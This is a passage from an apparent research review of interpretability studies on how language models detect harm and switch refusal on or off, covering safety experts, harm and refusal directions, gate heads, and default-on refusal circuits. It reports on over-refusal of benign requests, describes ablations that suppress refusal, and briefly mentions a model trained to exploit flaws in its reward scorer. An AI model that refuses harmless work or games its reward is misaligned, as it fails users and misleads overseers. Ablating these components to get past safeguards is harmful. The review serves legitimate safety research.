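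Counting only the router's first-choice expert is a particularly misleading way to measure dormancy. An expert that ranks first on harmful prompts and second on harmless ones would appear to switch on for harm, even though it runs on both. In GPT-OSS, the first choice carries only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so the difference between ranks hardly affects the output. The four selected experts together hold 15% of the routing probability, slightly more than the 12.5% they would hold if the router weighted all experts equally. Marbut and colleagues conclude that the apparent "safety experts" in GPT-OSS largely disappear when the count includes all four.

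How much more often an expert runs on harmful prompts than on benign ones also poorly predicts its role in refusal. Across the three models, the correlation between this routing difference and how much the expert's extracted refusal signal changed the model's tendency to refuse ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Some experts may run more often on harmful prompts because of the prompts' topic, while others run equally often on harmful and benign prompts and contribute to refusal through what they compute.

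### Shared experts run on every token

Many recent models also have shared experts, which bypass the router. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, list the DeepSeek V2 and V3 models, Kimi-K2, Llama 4 and several Qwen models among them. The output of a layer is then

$$h(x) = \sum_{s} g_s(x) + \sum_{e} r_e(x)\,f_e(x),$$

where $g_s$ are the shared experts, $f_e$ are the routed experts, and $r_e(x)$ is 1 if the router picks expert $e$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum has no switch, so a shared expert can't be dormant through routing. Developers introduced shared experts to hold knowledge that many kinds of text need, so that routed experts don't each have to learn it.

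Meng and colleagues looked for safety neurons in shared and routed experts by comparing activations on harmful and benign prompts. In four models, the proportion of safety neurons in shared experts was 0.63 to 0.89 times that in routed experts. They argue that safety neurons in shared experts contribute on every token, while those in routed experts contribute only when the router picks that expert.

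The similar proportions may partly result from the method. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if the size of its activation difference is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If Meng and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation separately for each expert, as their notation suggests, nearly every expert will have some neurons above the cutoff, however weakly it responds to harm. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% of values lie that far above the mean, and the paper classifies 1% to 3% of neurons as safety neurons.

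Meng and colleagues select safety neurons by a difference in activation, so some of those in a shared expert may be inactive on benign prompts even though the expert runs on every token.

Meng and colleagues' training experiment gives better evidence of what a shared expert can do. They trained small additions to the shared experts of DeepSeekMoE-16B and left the router and routed experts unchanged. The share of harmful prompts the model answered fell from 61.3% to 8.5%, while its average score on five ordinary benchmarks fell only from 43.9% to 43.4%. A component that runs on every token can therefore make a model refuse many more harmful requests with little effect on exam questions and arithmetic, though these benchmarks don't test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

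## How does detecting harm switch refusal on?

When someone asks a chat model how to build a bomb, the harmful word is inside the request, but the refusal starts several tokens later, after the template has closed the user's turn. Some components must carry information about harm from the request to where the answer begins. If that path works like a switch, everything after it could stay inactive on benign prompts, but if it raises or lowers a signal that is always present, the later components would be active on benign prompts too.

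### Harm at the end of the request, refusal in the template

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two token positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B: the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token after it. The residual stream at both positions can contain information about the whole request, but removing the template tokens after the instruction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3.

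This is only weak evidence that refusal forms in the template, because chat models are rarely given prompts without those tokens and may behave oddly without them. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar drop in two other models and attributed it to the unfamiliar format. It also found that refusal features were most active on the closing template tokens, which is better evidence that refusal forms in the template.

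Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harm and refusal usually occur together. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions, namely harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They scored each residual-stream vector $h$ by

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average vector for one group of well-behaved cases. A positive score means that $h$ is closer to the refused harmful instructions.

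At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model accepted scored closer to the harmful average, and harmless instructions that it refused scored closer to the harmless average. At the last template token, the scores instead matched the model's decision to accept or refuse. This pattern held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the refusal signal appeared only in later layers.

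However, the accepted harmful instructions may differ between the two positions. For the instruction token, the researchers could use requests that the model accepts only when the template tokens are missing. For the template token, they used a benchmark with categories that models often accept, perhaps because the harm is less obvious. A plot of individual instructions in Llama 2 avoids this problem because each instruction has both scores. Refused harmless instructions have low harm scores, and many accepted harmful ones have positive harm scores.

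A benign request can activate the refusal signal without activating the harm signal. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, although a strangle is an ordinary trading strategy. Refusal must therefore also depend on something besides a correct judgement of harm.

The harm signal isn't reliably low on benign prompts either. Zhao and colleagues classified prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, by the sign of the harm score averaged over layers. The score was positive for 16.5% of the safe prompts in Llama 3, 19.9% in Qwen2 and 64.7% in Llama 2. The researchers attribute this to the narrow set of 200 examples used to define the two averages, which is plausible. But this measure therefore can't show that harm detection stays dormant in everyday conversations.

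### The reply-inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction (the difference between the averages at the instruction token) or the refusal direction to a harmless instruction can make a model refuse it. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals 94% of the time at the best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. So we can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model now treats the request as harmful or is just more inclined to refuse.

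These two explanations predict different answers in the reply-inversion test, which adds the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after the instruction. The model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Recognising harm should therefore produce the agreeable "Certainly", while a general push towards refusal should produce "No".

| Direction added to a harmless instruction | Ordinary request | Request with the question added |
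|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Often refuses | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

The reverse interventions on harmful instructions gave matching results. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The comparison is uneven because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. In a further experiment on Qwen2, they applied the refusal direction only to the instruction tokens, where it could alter the model's judgement of the request without acting directly on the reply. It had almost no effect, which counts against the possibility that the refusal direction also makes the request seem harmful but a stronger push towards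 the word "No" hides this effect.

The different effects of the two directions are the clearest evidence that they are separate, but their geometry is also consistent with this. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. For comparison, the average similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for new instructions that the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

Models also seem to have a step between detecting harm and refusing that can fail. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models use the harm signal to decide whether to refuse, but that the signal isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

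A model may have several partly separate harm signals that feed a more general refusal signal. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. In the reply-inversion test on requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting that category's harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" every time, while subtracting the harmfulness direction for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time.

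These experiments used whole residual-stream vectors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They show that harm detection and refusal can be separated, but they don't identify the components that connect them.

### How much does refusal depend on harm features?

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* tests the connection between harm detection and refusal using sparse autoencoder features. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, the researchers listed the 20 features that seemed most important to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They called the features that appeared on all seven lists refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). They treated the rest as harm features because many corresponded to particular subjects, such as violence or drugs.

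They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features on the closing template tokens. If $A$ is the refusal features' normal activation and $A'$ is their activation after this change, the suppression rate is

$$\frac{A - A'}{A}.$$

The rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, so the refusal features lost about half of their activation. Applying the same change to randomly chosen features, in groups 100 times larger, gave rates of 0.05 and 0.19. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", a typical first word of a refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

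The suppression rate measures activation inside the model, not the share of requests it stops refusing. This matters because the two models' refusal features lost nearly the same proportion of activation, but the probability of "I" fell almost twice as much in Gemma as in the other model.

Multiplying a feature by −3 also does more than silence it. A feature with an activation of 2 goes to −6, which is four times the change from setting it to zero. If the effect were proportional, silencing the harm features would lower the refusal features by only 12% or 13%. The effect may not be proportional, but a rate of about 0.5 doesn't mean that harm features normally supply half of the refusal signal.

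The random control is less demanding than it looks, because most features are at zero on any given token and multiplying zero by −3 changes nothing. The larger groups partly make up for this. A better-matched control would use unrelated features that are about as active as the harm features.

The researchers' choice of features is also a problem, because they considered only the ten in each layer that were most similar to the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity to that direction was 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features. Reversing a harm feature therefore immediately subtracts some of the refusal direction from the residual stream, before any later component responds to the loss of harm information. This overlap could account for part of the drop in refusal features.

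The study comments directly on dormancy only once, noting that refusal features have "minimal or zero activation on harmless prompts", so multiplying them has little effect there. This is what we would expect if refusal features switched on in response to harm. But the study mentions this only to explain its choice of intervention and gives no activation values, and an autoencoder feature can read zero even when a weaker signal is present.

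### Searching for a gate

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looks for the components that convert harm detection into refusal. He proposes that in each of three models, one attention head acts as a gate, and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal it starts. The gate can't produce a refusal without the later computation, so he doesn't regard it as a complete switch.

The most detailed results come from Qwen3-8B, but they concern political censorship rather than requests for dangerous help. The model was tested on 120 pairs of questions, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?" According to automated labels, Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen. So the presence of sensitive content was usually not enough to make Qwen refuse.

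Frank combines four methods. The first, attribution, measures how much each head's output directly raises the scores of refusal words relative to the first word of an ordinary answer. He subtracts the result on the control question from the result on the sensitive one. The proposed gate, head 17 in layer 17, ranked only 292nd of Qwen's 1,152 heads and contributed less than 1% of the direct effect, so a search based on attribution alone would have missed it.

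The second method, directional intervention, weakens and reverses the part of a head's activation that corresponds to sensitive content, then tests whether the model becomes more likely to give the answer it gave to the control question. Head 7 in layer 22 had the largest effect, reducing the gap between sensitive and control prompts by 8.8%. The proposed gate ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

The third method, activation interchange, swaps a head's activations between the two prompts in a pair. Let $\ell(s)$ and $\ell(c)$ measure how unlikely the control answer is after the sensitive prompt $s$ and after the control prompt $c$. (The measure is the average negative log-probability per token, so a higher number means a less likely answer.) For head $h$,

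$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)},$$

where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head receives its activations from the control prompt. In practice, Frank averages the numerators and denominators over all pairs before dividing. Necessity measures how much of the gap closes when the head behaves as it would on the control prompt. Sufficiency measures how much of the gap appears when only that head behaves as it would on the sensitive prompt.

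The last method, knockout, tests whether later heads depend on the gate by removing the gate's output and measuring whether those heads then contribute less to refusal words.

| Model | Proposed gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that contributed less without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
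| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The gate's attention in Qwen also suggests that it responds to sensitive content. It attends mainly to the sensitive token in a politically sensitive question, but to punctuation in a matched control with the same syntax. The later amplifier heads attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so they probably don't read the sensitive word directly.

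However, some heads that look inactive from their attention pattern still have sizeable outputs, so Qwen's gate may not be inactive on control prompts just because it attends to punctuation.

### How much does one head matter?

To illustrate the effect sizes with invented scores, suppose the control answer scores 0.5 after the control question and 2.5 after the sensitive one. A necessity of 1.13% means replacing the gate's activations lowers the 2.5 to about 2.48. A sufficiency of 0.34% means the opposite swap raises the 0.5 to about 0.51.

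The effect in Qwen is unlikely to be noise. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times, and no random version matched the gate's combined score. However, he tested just ten of the 1,152 heads with interchange, so the result shows only that this head was the strongest of those ten.

The effects may be so small partly because of how they were measured. In the example above, the control answer about the Berlin Wall becomes less likely after a question about Tiananmen Square even if the model is willing to discuss both. Because Qwen refused so few of the questions, much of the gap probably reflects the questions' different subjects. The gate could account for over 1% of the part of the gap that concerns refusal, but some of its measured effect could come from carrying information about the subject.

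Sufficiency can also be low because the control answer is already likely after the control prompt, and the log-probability of a likely answer changes little when its score falls slightly. Suppose the model chooses between just two words, with scores four points apart. Raising a word's score by half a point when it is the unlikely one changes its log-probability about 40 times as much as lowering its score by half a point when it is the likely one. Qwen's lower sufficiency therefore isn't good evidence that the gate works only in combination with other signals.

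The knockout results support the claim that the gate influences the later amplifier heads, but not that it controls them. On 20 pairs, removing Qwen's gate reduced later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average, while removing random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9%. The largest reduction for a random head was 7.7%. The gate matters more than those heads, but removing almost any head has some effect.

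Not all later heads weakened when the gate was gone. The contributions of head 6 in layer 22 of Qwen and head 13 in layer 16 of Phi increased, although Frank elsewhere calls the Phi head that model's top amplifier. If a head only amplified the gate's signal, its contribution should have fallen. These heads may receive the signal by another route, or compensate for the missing gate.

Phi's behaviour strongly suggests redundancy. It refused 30 of 30 harmful requests both with and without its gate head. In a later test with human raters, it refused 33 of 33 with the head and 32 of 33 without it. Disabling ten heads spread over several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. A sample of 33 is too small to rule out a modest effect of the single head, but it is enough to show that not every refusal in Phi has to pass through that head.

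Even in Gemma, which had the largest necessity score, a broader intervention on several heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. A head can measurably affect the model's internal scores without determining the model's output.

MLP blocks also contribute to refusal without going through the gate. They supplied about 23% of Qwen's direct push towards refusal words on the full set of political questions, and about 61% on sets about a single topic. When Frank measured interchange by its effect on an internal signal for sensitive content, the leading MLP blocks had effects between 5.2 and 8.7, while the gate's effect was around 2. The comparison favours the MLP blocks because the gate is a single head, but the result still shows that much of the relevant computation happens outside the proposed gate.

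### From detection heads to refusal heads

Testing a whole group of heads reveals a stronger connection. *From Detection to Refusal* uses prompts that differ in a single word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. For each head, it calculates the detection score

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{harmful}}(t) - A_{\text{neutral}}(t)\big],$$

where $A(t)$ is the attention from the last prompt token to the word that differs. Heads with the highest scores are detection heads. They look at "bomb" more than they look at "model" in the same place.

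The study first computes the average difference between the residual stream during replies to harmful prompts and during replies to neutral ones. It defines refusal heads as those whose output during replies to harmful prompts points most strongly along that difference. It doesn't compare this output with the head's output during ordinary answers, so a head that sends a steady signal throughout every reply could also qualify.

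The researchers then swapped the detection heads' output between the two prompts in a pair and left all earlier computation unchanged. Swapping in either direction affected the refusal heads, which would not have happened if the detection and refusal heads merely responded to the same earlier signal.

In five of six models, replacing the harmful prompt's detection output with that of the matching neutral prompt closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contributions. Giving the neutral prompt the harmful prompt's detection output produced 39.4% to 70.6% of the gap. These effects are far larger than the effects of Frank's single heads, partly because the swap involves many heads and partly because the study measures the refusal heads rather than the final answer.

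The difference between the two directions says something about how the inputs combine. Suppose the refusal heads have two equal inputs, one from the detection heads and one from elsewhere:

| How the two inputs combine | Gap closed by removing detection | Gap produced by adding detection |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 100% | 0% |
| Their effects add up | 50% | 50% |
| Either one is enough | 0% | 100% |

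Adding the detection signal had a larger effect than removing it in all six models, which places them between the last two rows. Other inputs seem to keep the refusal heads partly active when a harmful prompt loses its detection signal. We would expect this asymmetry from partly redundant paths, although other kinds of nonlinearity could also produce it.

Llama 3 was the exception, with effects of just 0.7% and 18.2%. Yet when Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the same model, it refused 94% of harmless instructions. A harm signal can evidently cause refusal in Llama 3 with little contribution from these detection heads. The direction may act through MLP blocks, or through heads that the word-swapping test doesn't find.

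### A switch, an amplifier or several paths?

*From Detection to Refusal* also measured its detection heads and refusal heads on benign prompts. The table shows each group's average contribution to the refusal direction at the last prompt token. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and GSM8K contains math problems.

| Prompts | Llama 2: detection / refusal | Guanaco: detection / refusal | Qwen3: detection / refusal |
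|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
| OR-Bench | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| Neutral | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |
| Difficult exam questions | 0.014 / 0.119 | 0.009 / 0.096 | 0.033 / 0.066 |
| GSM8K | 0.006 / 0.117 | 0.010 / 0.084 | 0.019 / −0.054 |

The detection heads come fairly close to zero on mathematics prompts, at 7% to 9% of their level on harmful prompts, but reach 18% to 31% on neutral prompts. The refusal heads are relatively more active on neutral prompts, where their contribution is 27% of the harmful level in Qwen3, 33% in Guanaco and 63% in Llama 2. Because of the zero-point problem, these values don't prove that the heads push towards refusing a neutral request, but a dormant component would not produce them.

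On average, the refusal heads don't behave like a switch, which would stay at a constant level until detection passed some point and then rise sharply. In Llama 2 and Guanaco, a straight line from the mathematics problems to the harmful prompts predicts the refusal heads' contribution on the other three sets to within 0.015. In Qwen3, their contribution is above such a line on all three sets, whereas a late jump would put it below.

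A graded signal is a simpler explanation for the straight line in Llama 2 than a switch that is on for some prompts and off for others. Averaging across prompts can make such a switch look gradual, but to produce this line, about a quarter of the neutral prompts would have to be in the same state as the harmful ones. That seems too many for requests as innocuous as making a model from household items.

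Results from the same model suggest that these heads aren't the whole mechanism. Llama 2 refused 69% of sampled OR-Bench prompts in the study's over-refusal test, which identified refusals by their wording. Yet its refusal heads contributed no more on OR-Bench than on neutral prompts (0.145 versus 0.148). Something else must separate the borderline requests that Llama 2 refuses from ordinary ones, whether at other heads, in MLP blocks or later in the reply.

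A graded internal signal can produce what looks like a switch in behaviour, even if no single component turns on at that moment. If a model always picks the word with the highest score, its reply begins with "Here" until "I" scores slightly higher, and then the reply becomes a refusal.

Frank varied the strength of the sensitive-content signal in Qwen and found that the threshold for refusal differed by subject. When he added the signal to control questions, the strongest setting produced refusals for 75% of those paired with questions about Xinjiang and 50% of those paired with questions about internet censorship. It never produced refusals for those paired with questions about Hong Kong. These percentages are rough, with eight prompts per subject, but a single threshold on detection strength can't easily explain why the same signal leads to refusal in one subject and not in another.

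The experiments suggest that several parallel paths carry graded signals, and that harm can influence refusal at more than one point. The proposed gate heads seem only to contribute to those paths, because no experiment found a single head whose removal reliably stops refusal. It is less certain that harm always raises refusal from a low level, because a model that refuses by default unless something in the request suppresses it could respond to many of these swaps in the same way.

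## Are some refusals on by default and switched off for ordinary questions?

A refusal doesn't have to start with the detection of a problem. A model could carry a push towards refusal in every conversation and suppress it whenever it recognises a request that it can answer. To compare the two wirings, suppose that a model refuses when

$$b + d - k > \theta.$$

Here $b$ is a push towards refusal present on every prompt, $d$ is evidence of a problem such as harm, $k$ is inhibition from features that activate on answerable requests, and $\theta$ is the threshold. If $b$ is below $\theta$, refusal is off by default, and the model refuses only when $d$ raises the total above $\theta$. If $b$ exceeds $\theta$, refusal is on by default, and the model answers only when $k$ lowers the total below $\theta$.

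Suppose the threshold is 5. A default-off model with $b = 1$ and no inhibition has a total of 1 on a question about soup. A default-on model with $b = 8$ and $k = 7$ also has a total of 1. The final refusal signal is equally low in both, so a low signal on benign prompts doesn't tell us which wiring a model has. The wirings differ in what they predict for the other components:

| | Off by default | On by default |
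|---|---|---|
| Activity on a benign prompt | Refusal signal low, with nothing holding it down | Refusal signal low, inhibitor active |
| Removing the problem detector | The model stops refusing | The model can still refuse |
| Removing the inhibitor | Little or no effect | The model refuses benign requests |

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

The main evidence for default-on refusal comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the MLP blocks' outputs. They drew attribution graphs, which trace an output word back through the features that raised or lowered its score. These graphs describe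 the substitute network, so the researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them by changing features in Haiku itself.

When asked which sport an invented person named Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. According to the graph, features that fire broadly on text in chat format directly activate a group of "can't answer" features. The name and a general feature for first names also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. Together, these effects outweigh a parallel path from the word "sport" to naming a sport.

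When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Haiku then answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku declines by default and that recognising the subject suppresses this default.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports activation values for the Jordan question, a benign prompt that Haiku answers. On that question, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups run at 4% and 10% of their levels on the Batkin question. These refusal features are therefore almost silent, even though the proposed wiring has them on by default. The "known answer" features remain partly active on the Batkin question, at 28% of their Jordan level.

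The researchers tested the graph by strengthening or reversing groups of features:

| Question | Change | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", opening a refusal (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" strengthened (+5×) | "Chess" (51%) |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" strengthened (+20×) | "I", opening a refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" strengthened (+20×) | "Basketball" (99%) |
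| Jordan | "Known answer" reversed (−20×) | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |

The second row is good evidence that the "known answer" features can inhibit refusal. The last row comes closest to removing the inhibitor, but its result is less clear. Both refusal-side groups became more active, but Haiku produced words that suggest uncertainty instead of its usual apology. The intervention also set the features to a large negative value, whereas removing them would set them to zero. Lindsey and colleagues generally needed high intervention strengths, and infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

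A question about a real researcher gave a cleaner result. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. This fits the prediction for removing an inhibitor, though again the researchers had to reverse the features, not just turn them off.

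So the inhibitory connection is better established than the claim that the default push would cause a refusal by itself. It is also uncertain how general the default is. The researchers looked at the connections in a few graphs and inferred that the "can't answer" features receive activation on any chat prompt. They obtained satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't report how active these features are on a varied set of requests, such as recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

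The researchers did count how often other features were active, in a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies. One feature representing those flaws was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. Training can therefore make the chat format activate a feature, whatever the user asks. The same count for "can't answer" features would show whether the chat format activates them too.

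### Known and unknown entities in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Gemma 2. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used the same kind of separation score as Joad and colleagues, subtracting how often each feature fired at the last token of the entity's name for one kind of entity from how often it did for the other.

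Some features fired almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the altered film title "20 Angry Men". The best "known" feature was active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some without intervention and nearly all when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature. Removing that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As in Haiku, the interventions were large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

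These results support a link between recognising an entity and declining to answer, but they don't establish that refusal is on by default. The "unknown" feature could respond to unfamiliarity, or it could be on for every name until familiarity suppresses it, and its firing rates would be the same either way. The selection method also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens, so it would have excluded a "can't answer" feature that fired throughout every conversation.

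The "unknown" entity feature can also interfere with retrieving facts, in addition to promoting a refusal. In Gemma, some attention heads copy facts from the entity's name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied questions that Gemma 2B answered rather than refused, looking for features that differed between right and wrong answers. One feature associated with unknown or undisclosed information was more active before a wrong answer than before a right one in about 73% of comparisons. A signal of uncertainty can therefore vary across benign questions without causing a refusal. The researchers didn't test whether this feature promotes refusal, so the result only suggests that a refusal component can be active too weakly to cause a refusal.

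*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) challenges the idea that such signals reflect whether an answer is true, and argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, which can also happen before a false answer. The training set combined 1,000 questions that had led to errors, which models were trained to refuse, with 1,000 they had answered correctly. When the training errors didn't draw on knowledge of the subject, the models learned to refuse similar questions, but they refused only 28% of questions where the error did draw on such knowledge. Training directly on questions of the latter kind raised the rate only to 33%. The Karpathy example is similar, because an inhibitor that responds to familiarity can switch off a refusal even when the model lacks the fact.

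### Harmful requests activate a separate chain

Lindsey and colleagues describe a different circuit for harmful requests. In their example, a user asks Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which release a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either chemical alone but refuses to advertise the combination.

In the attribution graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These activate "harmful request" features, then features for refusing, and finally features that promote "I" as the first word. Suppressing the danger features weakened the features later in the chain and stopped the initial refusal, as we would expect if harm detection switches refusal on.

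This chain also receives input from the chat format. The features for the user and assistant roles normally support Haiku's standard refusal and inhibit its safety warning. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku gave an immediate warning instead. Lindsey and colleagues call the standard apology a "default refusal", meaning the usual form of a refusal, not a signal that is on for every prompt.

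Haiku writes the advertisement for bleach alone when asked in the same chat format, so the format isn't normally enough to cause a refusal. The harmful-request chain may be off by default and need evidence of danger to turn on, or something in the harmless request may inhibit it. A graph of a refused request can't rule out inhibition, because it shows only features active on that request, and an inhibitor for harmless requests would be inactive. The researchers found the inhibitors in the sports example by tracing the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question, which Haiku answered. The equivalent test for harm would be to trace the "harmful request" features on the request for an advertisement for bleach alone.

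Lindsey and colleagues traced a general "harmful request" feature back to earlier features for assassination, criminals and blackmail. These earlier features mostly respond to ordinary text like that in pretraining data, so a question about a historical assassination could plausibly activate them. The later "harmful request" features typically respond to inappropriate requests in a chat. The early features may therefore be active on many benign prompts while the later ones stay mostly inactive, but the researchers inferred what the features respond to from example texts and don't report how often they fire.

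They also found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on pretraining data, so they suggested that a model learns separate categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects these categories to general "harmful request" features. A measurement in OLMo-3 is consistent with this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the tuned model's refusal direction with a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the base model, and found a cosine similarity of 0.155. Fine-tuning seems to have created most of the final direction. But a new direction could be either on or off by default, so the low similarity isn't evidence for either.

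### Does a shared refusal direction mean a shared default?

If refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for harm used the same mechanism, evidence that one is on by default might apply to the other. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether they do with 213 groups of four matched prompts. Each group contains a request the model can't answer (for example, because it concerns a fictional person), a request it should refuse for safety or privacy reasons, and an answerable version of each.

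Son and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the model's activations on answerable prompts from its activations on refused ones. In three chat models and three further-trained versions, the highest cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. The directions differed more in late layers, where one was associated with words about uncertainty and the other with words about law and privacy. They propose that a shared process first commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason.

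A shared direction doesn't imply the same wiring before it. In the model at the start of this section, a default-on refusal differs from its answered control because the inhibition $k$ is missing:

$$b - (b-k) = k.$$

A default-off refusal differs because the model has detected a problem:

$$(b+d)-b = d.$$

Both differences point towards refusal, and the constant push $b$ cancels out of each. Son and colleagues' directions could therefore be closely aligned even if missing knowledge releases a refusal that was being suppressed, while harm activates one.

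The two kinds of refusal also differ. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more heavily on the shared component, while knowledge refusals also need a later check on whether the question is answerable.

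Other evidence is mixed on how much different kinds of refusal share components. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that the attention heads involved in hallucination notably overlap with those involved in refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), activating one set of features in Gemma 2 9B on ordinary prompts produced safety refusals, and activating another produced deflections about the model itself. The layer-by-layer results fit separate circuits better than two detectors feeding one shared refusal mechanism. However, deflecting a question about oneself is different from declining to answer because one lacks a fact. The two sets were less separate in a late layer, where suppressing the safety features also affected responses to self-referential prompts.

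### Where the tonic MLP signal fits

The tonic signal that Siu and colleagues found in MLP blocks could be part of the constant push $b$, and the attention outputs that point against refusal on harmless prompts could be an inhibitor. Siu and colleagues measured the MLP signal at a template token, so it may come from features attached to the chat format, like those in Haiku.

But a constant push toward refusal makes refusal the default only if it exceeds the threshold when nothing opposes it. The cosine similarities don't show whether the MLP push is that strong. The harm-selective late MLP blocks in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* and the gate head that Frank proposes are both consistent with harmful prompts adding to a constant push.

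The isolated circuits in *SafeEvo* are weak evidence in the other direction, because the components removed around them seem to have been suppressing refusal. To show that harm refusal is on by default, researchers would need to find components that recognise harmless requests, remove them, and see the model refuse a request for a recipe in its usual safety language. A confused answer would not be enough, since damage to the network could also cause one.

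## When does the gating go wrong?

A model can refuse a benign request, which is a false alarm, or answer a harmful one, which is a miss. Either mistake can start in harm detection or in the step from detection to refusal, and the reply alone usually doesn't show which.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Someone who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program, but the question combines a violent verb with a request for instructions, and chat models have sometimes refused questions like it. XSTest contains 250 handwritten safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench is a larger benchmark of the same kind, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts, including an especially hard subset. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement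 Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses OR-Bench's control set of 600 toxic prompts in ten categories to check that a model still rejects harmful requests.

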